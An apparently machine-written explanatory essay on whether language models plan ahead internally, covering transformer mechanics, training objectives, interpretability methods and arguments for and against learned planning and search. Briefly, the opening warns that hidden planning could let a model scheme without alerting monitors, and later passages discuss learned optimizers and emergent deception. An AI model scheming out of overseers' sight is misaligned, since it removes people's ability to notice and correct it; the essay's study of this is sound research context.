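# Do language models plan ahead? Internal planning, next-token prediction and the distinction between fast and deliberate thinking

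## What planning means in a system that predicts the next token

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT write by repeating this prediction, one token at a time. Their output often looks planned. For example, the second line of a couplet ends in a rhyme, and a program defines a variable on line 3 that it needs on line 40. Researchers disagree about whether anything inside the network corresponds to this apparent planning. The answer also matters for safety, because a model that plans without writing its plans down could scheme without alerting the people or programs that monitor its output, as Hanna and Ameisen warn in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

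Some of the disagreement over whether language models plan is about facts, but much of it comes from people using "planning" to mean different things. It therefore helps to look at what the model does before asking whether it plans.

### How a transformer writes

The network reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the prompt "So long and thanks for". A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next token, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a token that marks the end of the response.

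Each run is one forward pass, and the standard architecture for it is the transformer. Every token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin. The vector at a given layer and token position is called a hidden state. Each layer updates it in two steps. First, attention compares the current position with itself and every earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights, and adds in a weighted sum of what those positions held one layer below. Then a feedforward network processes each position separately. Attention never uses later positions, so nothing at position 5 depends on position 6.

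*TokenGate* (2026) explains that a language model stores two vectors per layer for every earlier token, a "key" and a "value". The model uses these to compute attention for each new token, so it doesn't have to recompute the earlier positions. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) argues formally that the stored vectors contain no information that isn't already in the hidden states. So if the model has a plan between one word and the next, the plan has to be in the hidden states.

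This design makes planning easier because later positions have access to earlier hidden states, so whatever the network works out at the end of one line of verse remains available throughout the next. But it also makes planning harder, because each token passes through a fixed number of layers and information only moves up through them. The output of layer 20 at one position can reach layer 21 at a later position but never layer 3. Only the sampled token goes back in at the bottom, so the lower layers can't use a conclusion formed near the top until it appears in the text.

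In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) cite a sceptical argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning by itself. Maar and colleagues grant that the argument also applies to hidden planning. They reply that a simpler, heuristic kind of planning may still be possible within this limit, much as people who are generally poor at planning still plan ahead when they speak.

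### What training rewards

Training comes in stages. In pretraining, the first of them, the network plays what Jurafsky and Martin call a Shannon game, after Claude Shannon's 1951 experiments in which a person guessed a text piece by piece and heard the right answer after each miss. The network does this over billions of tokens of mostly human text. Its score is the prediction loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

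Here T is the number of predictions, the w's are the tokens of the text, and p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Natural logarithms give the loss in nats. If the text above continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats. If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53 nats. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss.

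A model trained to predict the next token may still benefit from looking beyond it. By the chain rule of probability, which Jurafsky and Martin set out, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities. The losses over a text therefore add up to minus the log of the probability the model gives the whole text. A model with the lowest possible loss would give whole arguments and poems probabilities that match their frequency in human writing. The formula does not specify how a network might achieve this.

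Teacher forcing reduces the pressure to plan. During training, the network makes each prediction from the true text, regardless of what it predicted earlier. A model that would have set up a rhyme badly never has to finish that line, because the human author's words replace its own.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage for many current models, removes that protection. The model now writes complete attempts of its own, and a checker scores the result. In the usual set-up, which *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, each token counts as an action and the text so far as the state. Training raises the expected reward,

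$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, x is the problem, y the model's whole response and r the score. A single score at the end has to teach something about hundreds of tokens. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) gives a common solution: sample several responses to the same problem, subtract the group's average score from each response's score, divide by the standard deviation, and apply the resulting number to every token of that response. Tokens in better-than-average attempts become more likely, including the ones near the start.

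*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) studies both pretraining and reinforcement learning in chess. The models were first pretrained on human games from Lichess, drawn from a corpus of 54 billion tokens. To lower its loss, a model had to predict what a human would play, including blunders. The models were then trained on tactical puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise, so the reward for a first move also depended on the moves that followed. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that models face more pressure to plan when they suffer the consequences of their own poor planning in this way. If they are right, a result about a model that has only been pretrained may not carry over to one trained with reinforcement learning.

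### Forward and backward planning

In the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the token after "is" should be "an" rather than "a" only because "accountant" follows it. When a model predicts "an", "accountant" has yet to appear.

The probability of "an" is exactly the sum of the probabilities of all the continuations that begin with it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that people finish the sentence with "an accountant" 60% of the time, "an auditor" 10%, "a bookkeeper" 25% and some other phrase beginning with "a" 5%. The right probability for "an" is then 70%, and a good predictor must arrive at it. Two networks could do this and both output "an", but by different means. One might first represent "accountant" and get the article from that. The other might have learned that "an" tends to follow talk of financial records, without representing any profession.

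Hanna and Ameisen, who built one of their main tests on sentences like this, would say that only the first network plans. They set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at some later position. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that allow it to follow. So a representation of "accountant", present at "is", must cause the model to produce "an" next and then "accountant". Maar and colleagues define forward and backward planning in almost the same way, and count backward planning as successful only if the words in between make the goal word more likely.

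The idea is older than the debate about language models. *Planning, prospective memory, and decision-making* (Basso, 2013) discusses Clark's definition, in which a planner imagines a future goal as if it were already real and infers the intermediate states that lead to it. Basso objects that people's first image of a goal is accurate only in particular circumstances.

The backward condition excludes cases that might otherwise look convincing. At the word "Texas" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already hold a representation of Austin, and deleting that representation may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But the word in between, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was, so this example shows only forward planning.

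Being able to predict a later token from the model's hidden states is even weaker evidence of planning. If a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on only by adding two at each step, one could still use its hidden state at "4" to predict the token five places ahead with full confidence. Hanna and Ameisen use this example to criticize studies that treat successful decoding of future text from hidden states as evidence of planning.

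### Two things people call explicit planning

A model could represent "accountant" and write towards it without comparing it with "bookkeeper". Many people would hesitate to call that planning. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. In the paper, a system plans if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Comparing courses of action by their consequences is search, and a model that writes towards "accountant" without it hardly meets this standard.

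Some people reserve "explicit planning" for search of this kind. Maar and colleagues instead call planning explicit if the plan is part of the model's output, and implicit if it stays in the hidden activations. A network might compare several routes in its hidden states and print only the first move, which is explicit planning only in the first sense. A chatbot might print a five-step plan that follows the pattern of thousands of similar plans, without considering any alternative, which is explicit planning only in the second sense. It is safer to drop the word "explicit" and use *search* for comparing alternatives, *written planning* for plans in the output, and *internal planning* for plans held in hidden states, with or without search.

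A system can also find a good sequence of actions without search. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* proposes that, in familiar surroundings, brain circuits can settle on a whole sequence at once from goals and constraints, evaluating many futures in parallel. Search adapts more easily to new surroundings but is slower when a decision has to be made. The faster method may be relevant to language models because a network with a fixed number of layers per token has little time for each decision.

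### How claims about planning differ

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how far ahead a model's computation reaches from whether the model takes account of other valid continuations.

| Dimension | What it measures | The accountant sentence | A contrasting case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Tokens or actions between a representation and the output it concerns | Two tokens | A rhyme word already represented at the end of the previous line |
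| Depth | Dependent steps to work out before the first output | Two: the profession, then its article | A chess move that is good only because of the fifth move after it |
| Specificity | How exactly the representation determines the later output | One word | A rhyme sound, or the topic of the next paragraph |
| Options | How many alternatives the model weighs | Possibly one | Several routes for the same box in Sokoban |
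| Effect on earlier output | Whether the goal changes the words before it | Yes: "an" in place of "a" | No: "is" before "Austin" |

Distance and depth are the easiest to confuse. A novelist who knows on page 1 who the murderer is plans at great distance and perhaps with no depth. The chess case involves plenty of depth but almost no distance, since the move is the next output. The fixed number of layers limits depth, but it limits distance much less because attention can reach back to a hidden state from any number of tokens ago. Evidence that a model represents something far ahead is therefore little help in judging how much it can work out before it writes.

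### Probes, patching and steering

Since both networks print "an", researchers have to examine their hidden states to tell them apart. One way is to train a probe, a small and often linear model that predicts a property from hidden states. Here, the probe would predict the upcoming profession from the state at "is". If it does so correctly on new sentences, the information is present, but the model may never use it. The probe may also have computed the answer itself from traces of the input. To address this second problem, Bush and colleagues use very small probes (the smallest have 160 parameters) and compare them with probes given only the raw puzzle board. These controls don't show whether the model uses the information. In most of the models that *Where's the Plan?* (2026) covers, the hidden states at the line break of a couplet contain information consistent with a plan for the rhyme,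 but the models rely on the last word before the break instead.

Finding out what a hidden state does requires changing it. In patching, researchers run the model on two prompts and copy a hidden state from one run into the other. For example, they could copy the state at "is" from "Someone who studies living organisms is", where the answer is "a biologist", into the run about financial records. If the output changes from "an" to "a", the copied state contained whatever determines the article. It also contained much else, so patching is better for locating the cause than for identifying what it consists of.

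Steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden state, is more selective. Maar and colleagues average the hidden states at the ends of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", multiply the difference by 1.5 and add it at one position in a new prompt. If the following line ends on the "pain" sound, a representation at that position can control a rhyme several tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen intervene on smaller pieces, using an auxiliary network called a transcoder to break a layer's computation into features, each of which should ideally respond to one concept. Where the model has correctly written "an", they set the features for "accountant" to zero to test whether the model needed them. Where it has wrongly written "a", they multiply the features by five to see whether stronger features would have produced the right article.

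In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) combine reading a model's features and intervening on them in one test. The test is meant to distinguish planning from improvisation, in which the model picks each token as it comes and settles on the rhyme only when it gets there. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it promotes that word in the vocabulary and if subtracting it early changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output. They label the result "can't say" in two cases. If the later word is already in the prompt, the feature may only be tracking the prompt. If the steered model produces nonsense, the later word disappears along with everything else, so its absence means little. A milder form of the second problem affects all steering, since a strong enough push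 can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself.

A positive result on any of these tests may not show whether the network is searching. To detect search, we would want to see the network consider an option and drop it. Bush and colleagues therefore add a step between probing and intervening, in which they observe how a plan forms and changes while the network computes.

One view holds that a network can predict human text well enough only if it represents where the text is going and works towards it, so training on prediction produces models that plan. A second view holds that a large enough stock of learned shortcuts produces coherent text with little or no need to represent a goal in advance. A third holds that a single forward pass is too shallow for deliberation, and that models deliberate by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back.

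## The case that predicting human text produces planners

People usually write with a goal in mind, even if it is only to finish the sentence. A model that can infer the goal should predict the words leading to it better than a model that can't. Steinhardt (2023) bases the case for learned planning on this in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. People who teach or persuade choose their words for their effect on the reader, so their plans extend beyond the text. Much text is also about people with plans. To predict the next chapter of a novel, a model has to predict what a character who wants revenge will do. Steinhardt expects next-token predictors to plan less than models trained by reinforcement learning, but to acquire most of the same planning mechanisms, because "significant parts of their training distribution contain planning".

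Steinhardt relies on two rules of thumb about what models learn. The first is that a capability will probably emerge if it would lower the training loss, even if current models show little of it. This fits how models came to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, since knowing the task helps to predict what follows. The second is that complex heuristics tend to replace simple ones as models and datasets grow. Steinhardt admits that neither rule is a guarantee, because the loss could level off above zero, or other capabilities could lower it without any planning.

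Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a writer can take more ability than being one. Anyone can multiply two primes and write down the product followed by the factors, but a model has to factorise the product to predict them. Writers can also spend an hour or more on text, such as a rap battle, that the training loss rewards a model for predicting on the fly. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post object that we can't infer much about the score a particular system will reach from the best possible score on a task. That seems right, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that the reward for better prediction continues beyond human ability.

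### What knowing the destination is worth

Suppose that knowing where a passage is heading helps with only one token in 200, and that it lowers the loss there by 2 nats. The model then gives the right token e², or about 7.4, times its earlier probability, for instance 0.74 in place of 0.10. The average saving is

$$\frac{1}{200}\times 2 = 0.01 \text{ nats per token.}$$

If the model's average loss is 2 nats per token, this is an improvement of half a percent. It looks larger over a whole text because losses add up. A text of 1,000 tokens has five such places, and the reductions in loss total 10 nats, so a model that represents the destination gives the text about 22,000 times the probability that a model without it would.

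Training will tend to make the larger and easier reductions in error first. Gwern, in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), describes the likely order for a model that predicts one character at a time. Letter frequencies alone cut the error from 8 bits per character to about 5. Spelling, word associations and grammar follow. The gains are tiny by the time the model learns pronouns. Always choosing "she" for Janelle, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", cuts the error by less than 0.02 bits per character. Calling a character alive and then, ten sentences later, dead adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The last remaining errors, according to Gwern, include words that don't help build towards an essay's conclusion. At four characters per token, the 0.01 nats above come to about 0.004 bits per character, which puts them after pronouns in this order and well before the contradiction about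 the dead character.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured something close to this order. They trained small transformers from scratch on short stories and on Wikipedia articles, and found that the more training data a model had, the further back it could use earlier tokens. By their exponents, doubling that distance takes about 3.4 times as much data for the stories and 3.7 times for Wikipedia, and removes roughly a fifth of the loss that a longer context could still remove. These figures don't directly measure how far ahead a model looks. But clues to how a long text will continue are often far apart, so a model should need a lot of data before it learns to use them.

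Keeping track of the destination also takes up capacity that the network could use for something else, so a saving of 0.01 nats is worthwhile only when other uses of that capacity would save less. Gwern took seriously the possibility that models would keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning the harder material, but thought GPT-3's abilities had largely resolved this worry.

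### Search as a compact way to do well

The argument so far gives a reason for a model to represent goals. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason for it to learn search as well. The paper calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents.

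One of their arguments is that if training favours compact solutions, it might produce a general procedure for finding paths even from a single maze. Such a procedure is shorter to write down than a list of every turn in a long maze, and it works on any maze.

Their other argument is about variety. They measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. Training has P bits to spend on an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It can spread them over the N situations as ready-made responses, or it can spend f(x) of them on building a search procedure that supplies x bits afresh in whatever situation comes up. The best x maximises the total for each situation:

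$$x^{*}=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{x}\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Search is worthwhile when x is greater than f(x)/N, or equivalently when N is greater than f(x)/x. To use invented numbers, suppose a search procedure that can pick one option out of a million (x is about 20 bits) takes 10,000 bits to build (f(x)). It is then worth building if there are more than 500 kinds of situation (N). Hubinger and colleagues call the formula a toy model.

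The formula assumes that nothing learned in one situation helps in another, but in human text the same grammar, stock phrases and plots recur across millions of passages. The extreme variety of human text therefore favours search less than it seems to. Search should be worthwhile mainly in the parts of a text where little carries over from other passages, such as an original proof.

Hubinger and colleagues also list reasons why training might not produce a network that searches. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network doesn't need search for that game. Developers often use far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favours working out heuristics during training. A limit on running time has the same effect, and a fixed number of layers per token is a strict limit. Finally, gradient descent reaches a solution through small improvements, and a partly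 formed search procedure may not improve the network's performance.

In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"* (2024), the forum writers habryka and dxu discuss when search outperforms heuristics. dxu argues that a system represents a goal when the outcome is easier to describe than all the acceptable routes to it, which is more often the case when the routes are longer. habryka accepts much of this but doubts that it applies within a forward pass, since most kinds of search repeat a step many times. habryka had expected heuristics to fail long before the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and was surprised by how far models had got by reasoning about text token by token.

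### Inferring a plan and forming one

In pretraining, the author has already finished the text. What the model has to do is work out from the words so far what the author was up to, and then what such an author would write next. If g stands for a possible goal, then

$$p(w_{t+1}\mid w_{\le t})=\sum_{g} p(g\mid w_{\le t})\;p(w_{t+1}\mid g,\,w_{\le t}).$$

The factor p(g | w) is the probability of each goal given the text so far. Some evidence suggests that models estimate something like it. Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), argues that they sometimes infer rough, partial versions of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. But inferring a goal doesn't require the ability to achieve it. A spectator at a chess match may see that White is preparing an attack on the king without knowing how to carry it out.

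Planning could be involved in estimating the other factor, the probability of the next word given the goal. If White's next move is a standard one, the model can recall what players do in such positions, but otherwise it may have to find a move that works. The argument from goal-directed authors therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that models infer goals than to the claim that they work out how to reach them.

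Millidge points out in *The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) that many hypotheses about the minds behind a text can fit the same words. Even a perfect reasoner might be left with a wide range of possible goals, in which case inferring goals could not reduce the loss by the full 2 nats.

An author can also change what comes later, which a model in pretraining can't do. A novelist who notices that a clue gives away the ending can cut the clue. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum post, calls pretraining "consequence-blind" because, under teacher forcing, the model gains nothing by choosing words that would make the rest easier to predict. It can still gain by thinking ahead, for example about how an opponent will answer a chess move, and by preparing for later tokens. If it represents a plan to seize power, the plan belongs to the person whose words it is predicting.

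### When the model reads its own words

When a model is writing, there is no author to infer. If half of all mysteries with a certain opening end with the butler guilty and half with the nurse, the model could continue that opening in two ways. It could draw a culprit at random and write every clue to fit. Or it could predict each word from a mixture of butler stories and nurse stories, sample a word, and treat that word as evidence about which kind of story this is. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) note in *Shaking the foundations* that sampling an action from such a mixture is equivalent to drawing the hidden variable (here, the culprit) first and then acting on it. By the chain rule, the same is true of a whole story if the model updates correctly after every word. The two methods then give any particular mystery the same probability, so nobody could tell from the stories which method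 the model used.

A transformer can't use the first method in private, however. The text determines its hidden states, and randomness enters only when the sampling program picks a token. To settle on the butler before the text gives any hint, the network would have to settle on the butler every time it was given that opening. This would increase its pretraining loss. A model that gives each culprit a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats when the text names one of them. A model that gives the butler 0.99 has almost no loss in half the stories and a loss of 4.6 nats in the other half, or 2.3 on average. Pretraining therefore favours keeping both endings open until a sampled word makes one more likely. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily do so, because a model that always accuses the butler may still get the full reward.

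Suppose the model samples the word "knife", putting one in the butler's hand, and from then on a representation of the butler's guilt shapes the clues and leads to the confession. I would count this as planning even though the choice of goal was random. It meets Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions, which apply wherever the goal came from, and human writers pick culprits and rhymes arbitrarily too. It doesn't meet Bush and colleagues' standard, because the model never compared the endings by their consequences. A model that only kept each new sentence consistent with the earlier ones, without representing any ending, would meet neither the two conditions nor that standard.

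A language model can safely treat its own words as evidence in fiction, where the words determine the facts, but not when the facts were settled elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. Without that knowledge, the model picks a box at random. It then treats this choice as the expert's and predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. Their remedy is for the model to treat its own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what came before them.

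Something similar could happen in a proof. A mathematician who writes "we proceed by induction" has usually checked that induction will work. A model can write the sentence because mathematicians often do, and then follow that plan as though someone had checked it. Telling the model the goal in advance doesn't solve this, since Ortega and colleagues show that conditioning on a goal one has merely chosen can also create false confidence about the situation.

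### Must a predictor of planners plan?

Defenders of the view can reply that, however a model infers a planner's goal, it needs something like the planner's own reasoning to predict the next step well. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgment, and that a system able to reason about other people's optimization could probably use the same machinery for its own optimization. Steinhardt compares language models to AlphaZero, a program for chess, Go and shogi whose network learns to predict the results of a tree search and thereby comes to represent long-term plans implicitly.

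The comparison with AlphaZero supports the view less than it seems to. When dxu made the same comparison, habryka answered that the network might have only a heuristic model of the search. dxu agreed that the network's predictions would stop improving at some point, and that adding a real search would improve them further. So a network can learn much of what a search would conclude without searching. Some game-playing networks seem to learn search, but that doesn't show that predicting the output of planners is enough to produce search.

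Yudkowsky doesn't think that predictors must resemble what they predict either. Someone who can predict how a flint handaxe will chip isn't behaving like a handaxe, and Yudkowsky would be surprised if models trained on such a different task ended up thinking as people do. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a related point about evolution, which selected people for reproduction without making them think about reproduction when they do sums. The evolution comparison is a good answer to the claim that a next-token predictor can't plan because it only predicts tokens, but it isn't evidence that the model does plan.

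Steinhardt acknowledges that the fixed number of layers is also a problem. If an author worked through a chain of a thousand dependent steps, a single forward pass can't repeat the chain, even if doing so would lower the loss. The model has to find a shorter route to the same prediction, or fail to make it.

The argument that predicting planners leads a model to plan is strongest for passages where the situation is new, the next word depends on a plan, and the plan is short enough to work out in one pass. It has almost no weight for a routine business letter. Nobody knows how common the passages that favour the argument are. If they account for one token in 20,000 rather than one in 200, the same 2-nat improvement on those tokens reduces the average loss by only 0.0001 nats per token, and the model would learn many easier improvements first.

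## The case that learned shortcuts make internal planning unnecessary

A model can write a routine business letter with hardly any planning because its training data contains thousands of similar letters. Sceptics extend this explanation to most of what language models write. They argue that the people who wrote the training text did the planning, and the model learned from that text which words tend to follow in which contexts.

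### A route finder and a route table

Millidge's forum post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two ways to find a good response. A direct optimiser works one out when the situation arises, for example by exploring a tree of possible chess moves. An amortised optimiser applies a mapping from situations to good responses that it has already learned, usually from a large set of solved examples. Learning the mapping takes a lot of computation, but the average computation per use becomes small if the mapping is used enough times.

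In a town with 1,000 junctions and 3,000 stretches of road, a route finder that works outwards from one junction until it reaches another may have to check all 3,000 stretches for a single query. A route table lists the first turn to take for every pair of start and destination, which comes to about a million entries. A driver who passes 30 junctions looks up 30 turns. Filling in the table takes one run of the route finder per destination, or about 3 million steps, so it takes roughly 1,000 journeys for the table to save as many steps as were spent filling it in.

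The driver's 30 turns fit together, and some of the early ones make sense only because of later ones. Yet the table contains no complete route, and nothing compared alternatives during the journey. Sceptics think coherent text can arise in the same way.

In a new town, the table is useless, but the route finder needs only the new map and at most another 3,000 steps. Even in the old town, the table will keep sending drivers to a bridge after it closes. A neural network can't store an entry for every possible text, so it has to learn rules that cover many cases, such as "head towards the destination and prefer main roads". It does better than a table because these rules also work in unfamiliar towns that resemble the familiar ones, but they fail in a town where the only bridge is in the opposite direction from the destination.

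In symbols, let x be the situation (the map, the start and the destination), a a possible response and R(x, a) a measure of how good that response is. For every new x, the direct optimiser computes

$$a^{*}(x)=\operatorname*{arg\,max}_{a} R(x,a).$$

Amortised optimisation instead chooses the weights φ of a network f once, during training:

$$\varphi^{*}=\operatorname*{arg\,min}_{\varphi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,a^{*})\sim D}\big[L(a^{*},f_{\varphi}(x))\big].$$

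D is the set of solved examples, and L measures how far the network's answer is from the known solution. Pretraining has this form, where x is the text so far and a* is the next token. R doesn't appear in the second formula, so the network can give good answers without representing what makes them good.

Millidge points out that the two methods would differ even with unlimited computing power. The direct optimiser would find the best solution, while the amortised one would find the best estimate of what the solutions in its training data look like. If asked for a textbook from 2100, an amortised model should produce what people today imagine that textbook would contain.

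Reinforcement learning loosens this limit because the model learns from its own successful attempts. A commenter on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* compares two ways to get better answers from a language model. The first generates many answers to each question and keeps the one that a scoring model rates highest. The second trains the model against those scores until a single answer is usually good, which amortises the computation that the first method repeats for every question.

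The trained network may still contain more than shortcuts, because for some problems the best mapping may include a procedure that solves them directly. Millidge mentions evidence that language models can learn to solve new linear regression problems from examples in the prompt, possibly by running something like gradient descent internally. But Millidge, like habryka, thinks a forward pass is poorly suited to powerful search. Another commenter replies that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimiser needs, and that models imitate goal-directed people well enough to suggest something close to search. The imitation is weak evidence of search, since a driver who looks up routes in a table also appears goal-directed.

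Amortisation is a good argument against search, but a weaker one against planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense, which doesn't require search. In their accountant sentence, the model needs "accountant" one token later anyway, so finding it early may take little extra computation. A separate rule linking financial records to "an" would be one more thing to learn. A sceptic who denies that models represent goals at all has to argue that rules leading straight from the context to the next word are easier to learn. This is plausible for stock phrases but less so for unusual sentences.

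### What constant time rules out

Subbarao Kambhampati is a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argue that principled reasoning takes longer on harder problems. A language model spends the same time on each token however hard the question is, so they conclude that it can't do this kind of reasoning by itself.

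Their example is a yes-or-no question about whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. A program that searches for a proof will eventually find one if the theorem follows, but may run forever if it doesn't. The model answers after one forward pass either way. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, makes the same point in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, saying that the amount of computation that goes into an answer depends only on the size of the network and the number of tokens.

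"Constant" is slightly too strong, because attention uses every earlier token and a longer prompt therefore takes more computation. But this extra computation depends on the question's length, and a short question can be very hard.

The premise about reasoning is more doubtful. The logic example shows that no person or machine with limited time can answer every question of this kind. But a chess program that always looks exactly three moves ahead also has a fixed time limit, and it still searches. With 30 legal moves in each position, it has 27,000 sequences to examine, while looking ten moves ahead would mean examining about 590 trillion. So a time limit, such as a transformer's fixed number of layers, restricts how far a system can search but doesn't prevent it from searching.

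This restriction matters more for some tasks than for others. Maar and colleagues note that earlier programs wrote rhymed verse with fairly simple tools, so a model probably doesn't need much depth to steer a line towards a rhyme. The constant-time argument therefore has almost no force for rhyming, but it is a strong objection to the idea that a model solves a hard, unfamiliar puzzle before writing its first word.

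Kambhampati also argues that when models do solve puzzles, they retrieve something close to a known answer. In a column for Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati gives the example of the interview question about why manhole covers are round. It may have tested reasoning at first, but now it mostly shows who has studied lists of interview questions. To make retrieval harder, Kambhampati's group renamed the actions and objects in planning problems without changing their logic, and GPT-4's success rate fell sharply.

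It is less clear what would count as a success. The column says that training a model on planning problems would only turn planning into retrieval, even if the model's results improved. More recently, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning with a checker as compiling the checker's signal into the model's weights. That may well be right, but if every improvement from training counts as better retrieval, no test score could show that a model plans. Only evidence about how the model reaches its answers could settle the question.

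### Do errors compound?

LeCun has another argument, which concerns long answers. Suppose that each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing can undo them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^{n}.$$

With e = 0.01, the formula gives about 0.37 for n = 100 tokens and about 0.00004 for n = 1,000. On a slide, LeCun (2024) calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", although in the interview LeCun describes independence as "a very strong assumption". LeCun presented the formula again at a seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

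In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra and identifies its three assumptions: every position has the same error rate, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the first two. They argue that only 5–10% of tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context, and that serious errors are concentrated there. With k such tokens, their formula is

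$$P(\text{correct})\approx(1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

But concentrating the errors isn't enough to make long answers reliable. Suppose the average error rate is still 1%, but all the errors fall on 9 tokens in every 100. Each of those tokens then has an error rate of about 11%, and the chance of getting 100 tokens right is 0.35, slightly lower than if the errors were spread evenly. The formula helps only if k grows more slowly than n, or if the error rates fall as the text gets longer. Arbuzov and colleagues assume the slower growth in k but haven't measured it, and the evidence they cite for a stable share of about 9% suggests that k grows in proportion to n.

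Errors that depend on one another can also make accuracy worse. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a model of repetitive tasks in which a small error spreads through the rest of the output, so accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts.

The possibility of repair is a better reply. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and that a model on the wrong track returns with probability r. Over a long text, the chance of being on track settles at

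$$\frac{r}{r+e}.$$

For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 (an invented figure), this is 0.91, however long the text becomes. A model can recover by noticing a mistake and correcting it in the next sentence, or by running a program and reading the error message. Miranda proposes fitting a model of this kind to the success rates of systems that use a checker, such as a formal proof checker.

As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task takes 100,000 tokens, LeCun's formula implies that an agent has an even chance of success only if it makes fewer than about seven fatal errors per million tokens. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before models fail it half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, reports that this length is growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold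 before 2024. This growth could fit the formula if fatal errors became ten times rarer each year. But then the problem can be fixed without a major redesign, unless training with checkers and access to tools count as one.

These successes don't show that models plan internally, because an agent that tests and corrects its code could finish a long project without ever representing the end of it. A model that knows the right procedure could also fail on long tasks, so such failures don't show that models only use shortcuts. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, attribute failures on arithmetic and other repetitive tasks to small errors in attention that add up until they cross a threshold. They fit the accuracy of three models on these tasks with just two parameters, which they interpret as a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens.

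### What the view predicts

If models rely on shortcuts, they should do well on problems close to their training data. LeCun expects a model to produce a plan for travelling from New York to Paris if it has seen similar plans, and adds that most people also learn such plans from others. Nearly everyone who thinks models plan would also predict this success, so it is weak evidence for either side.

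Failure on unfamiliar problems that require looking many steps ahead is more informative, but a model that searches only a few steps ahead would also fail many of them. A better test varies familiarity and depth separately, because a model with limited search should solve unfamiliar problems that are shallow, while a model that relies on shortcuts may fail even these.

Two experiments come close to this test. According to Quanta Magazine, Nouha Dziri's team trained GPT-3, now a very old model, on 1.8 million multiplication problems, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit ones. When the model had to multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit number, it was right only 2% of the time. That problem takes 12 single-digit products, compared with 9 for two three-digit numbers, so the extra depth seems too small to explain the failure.

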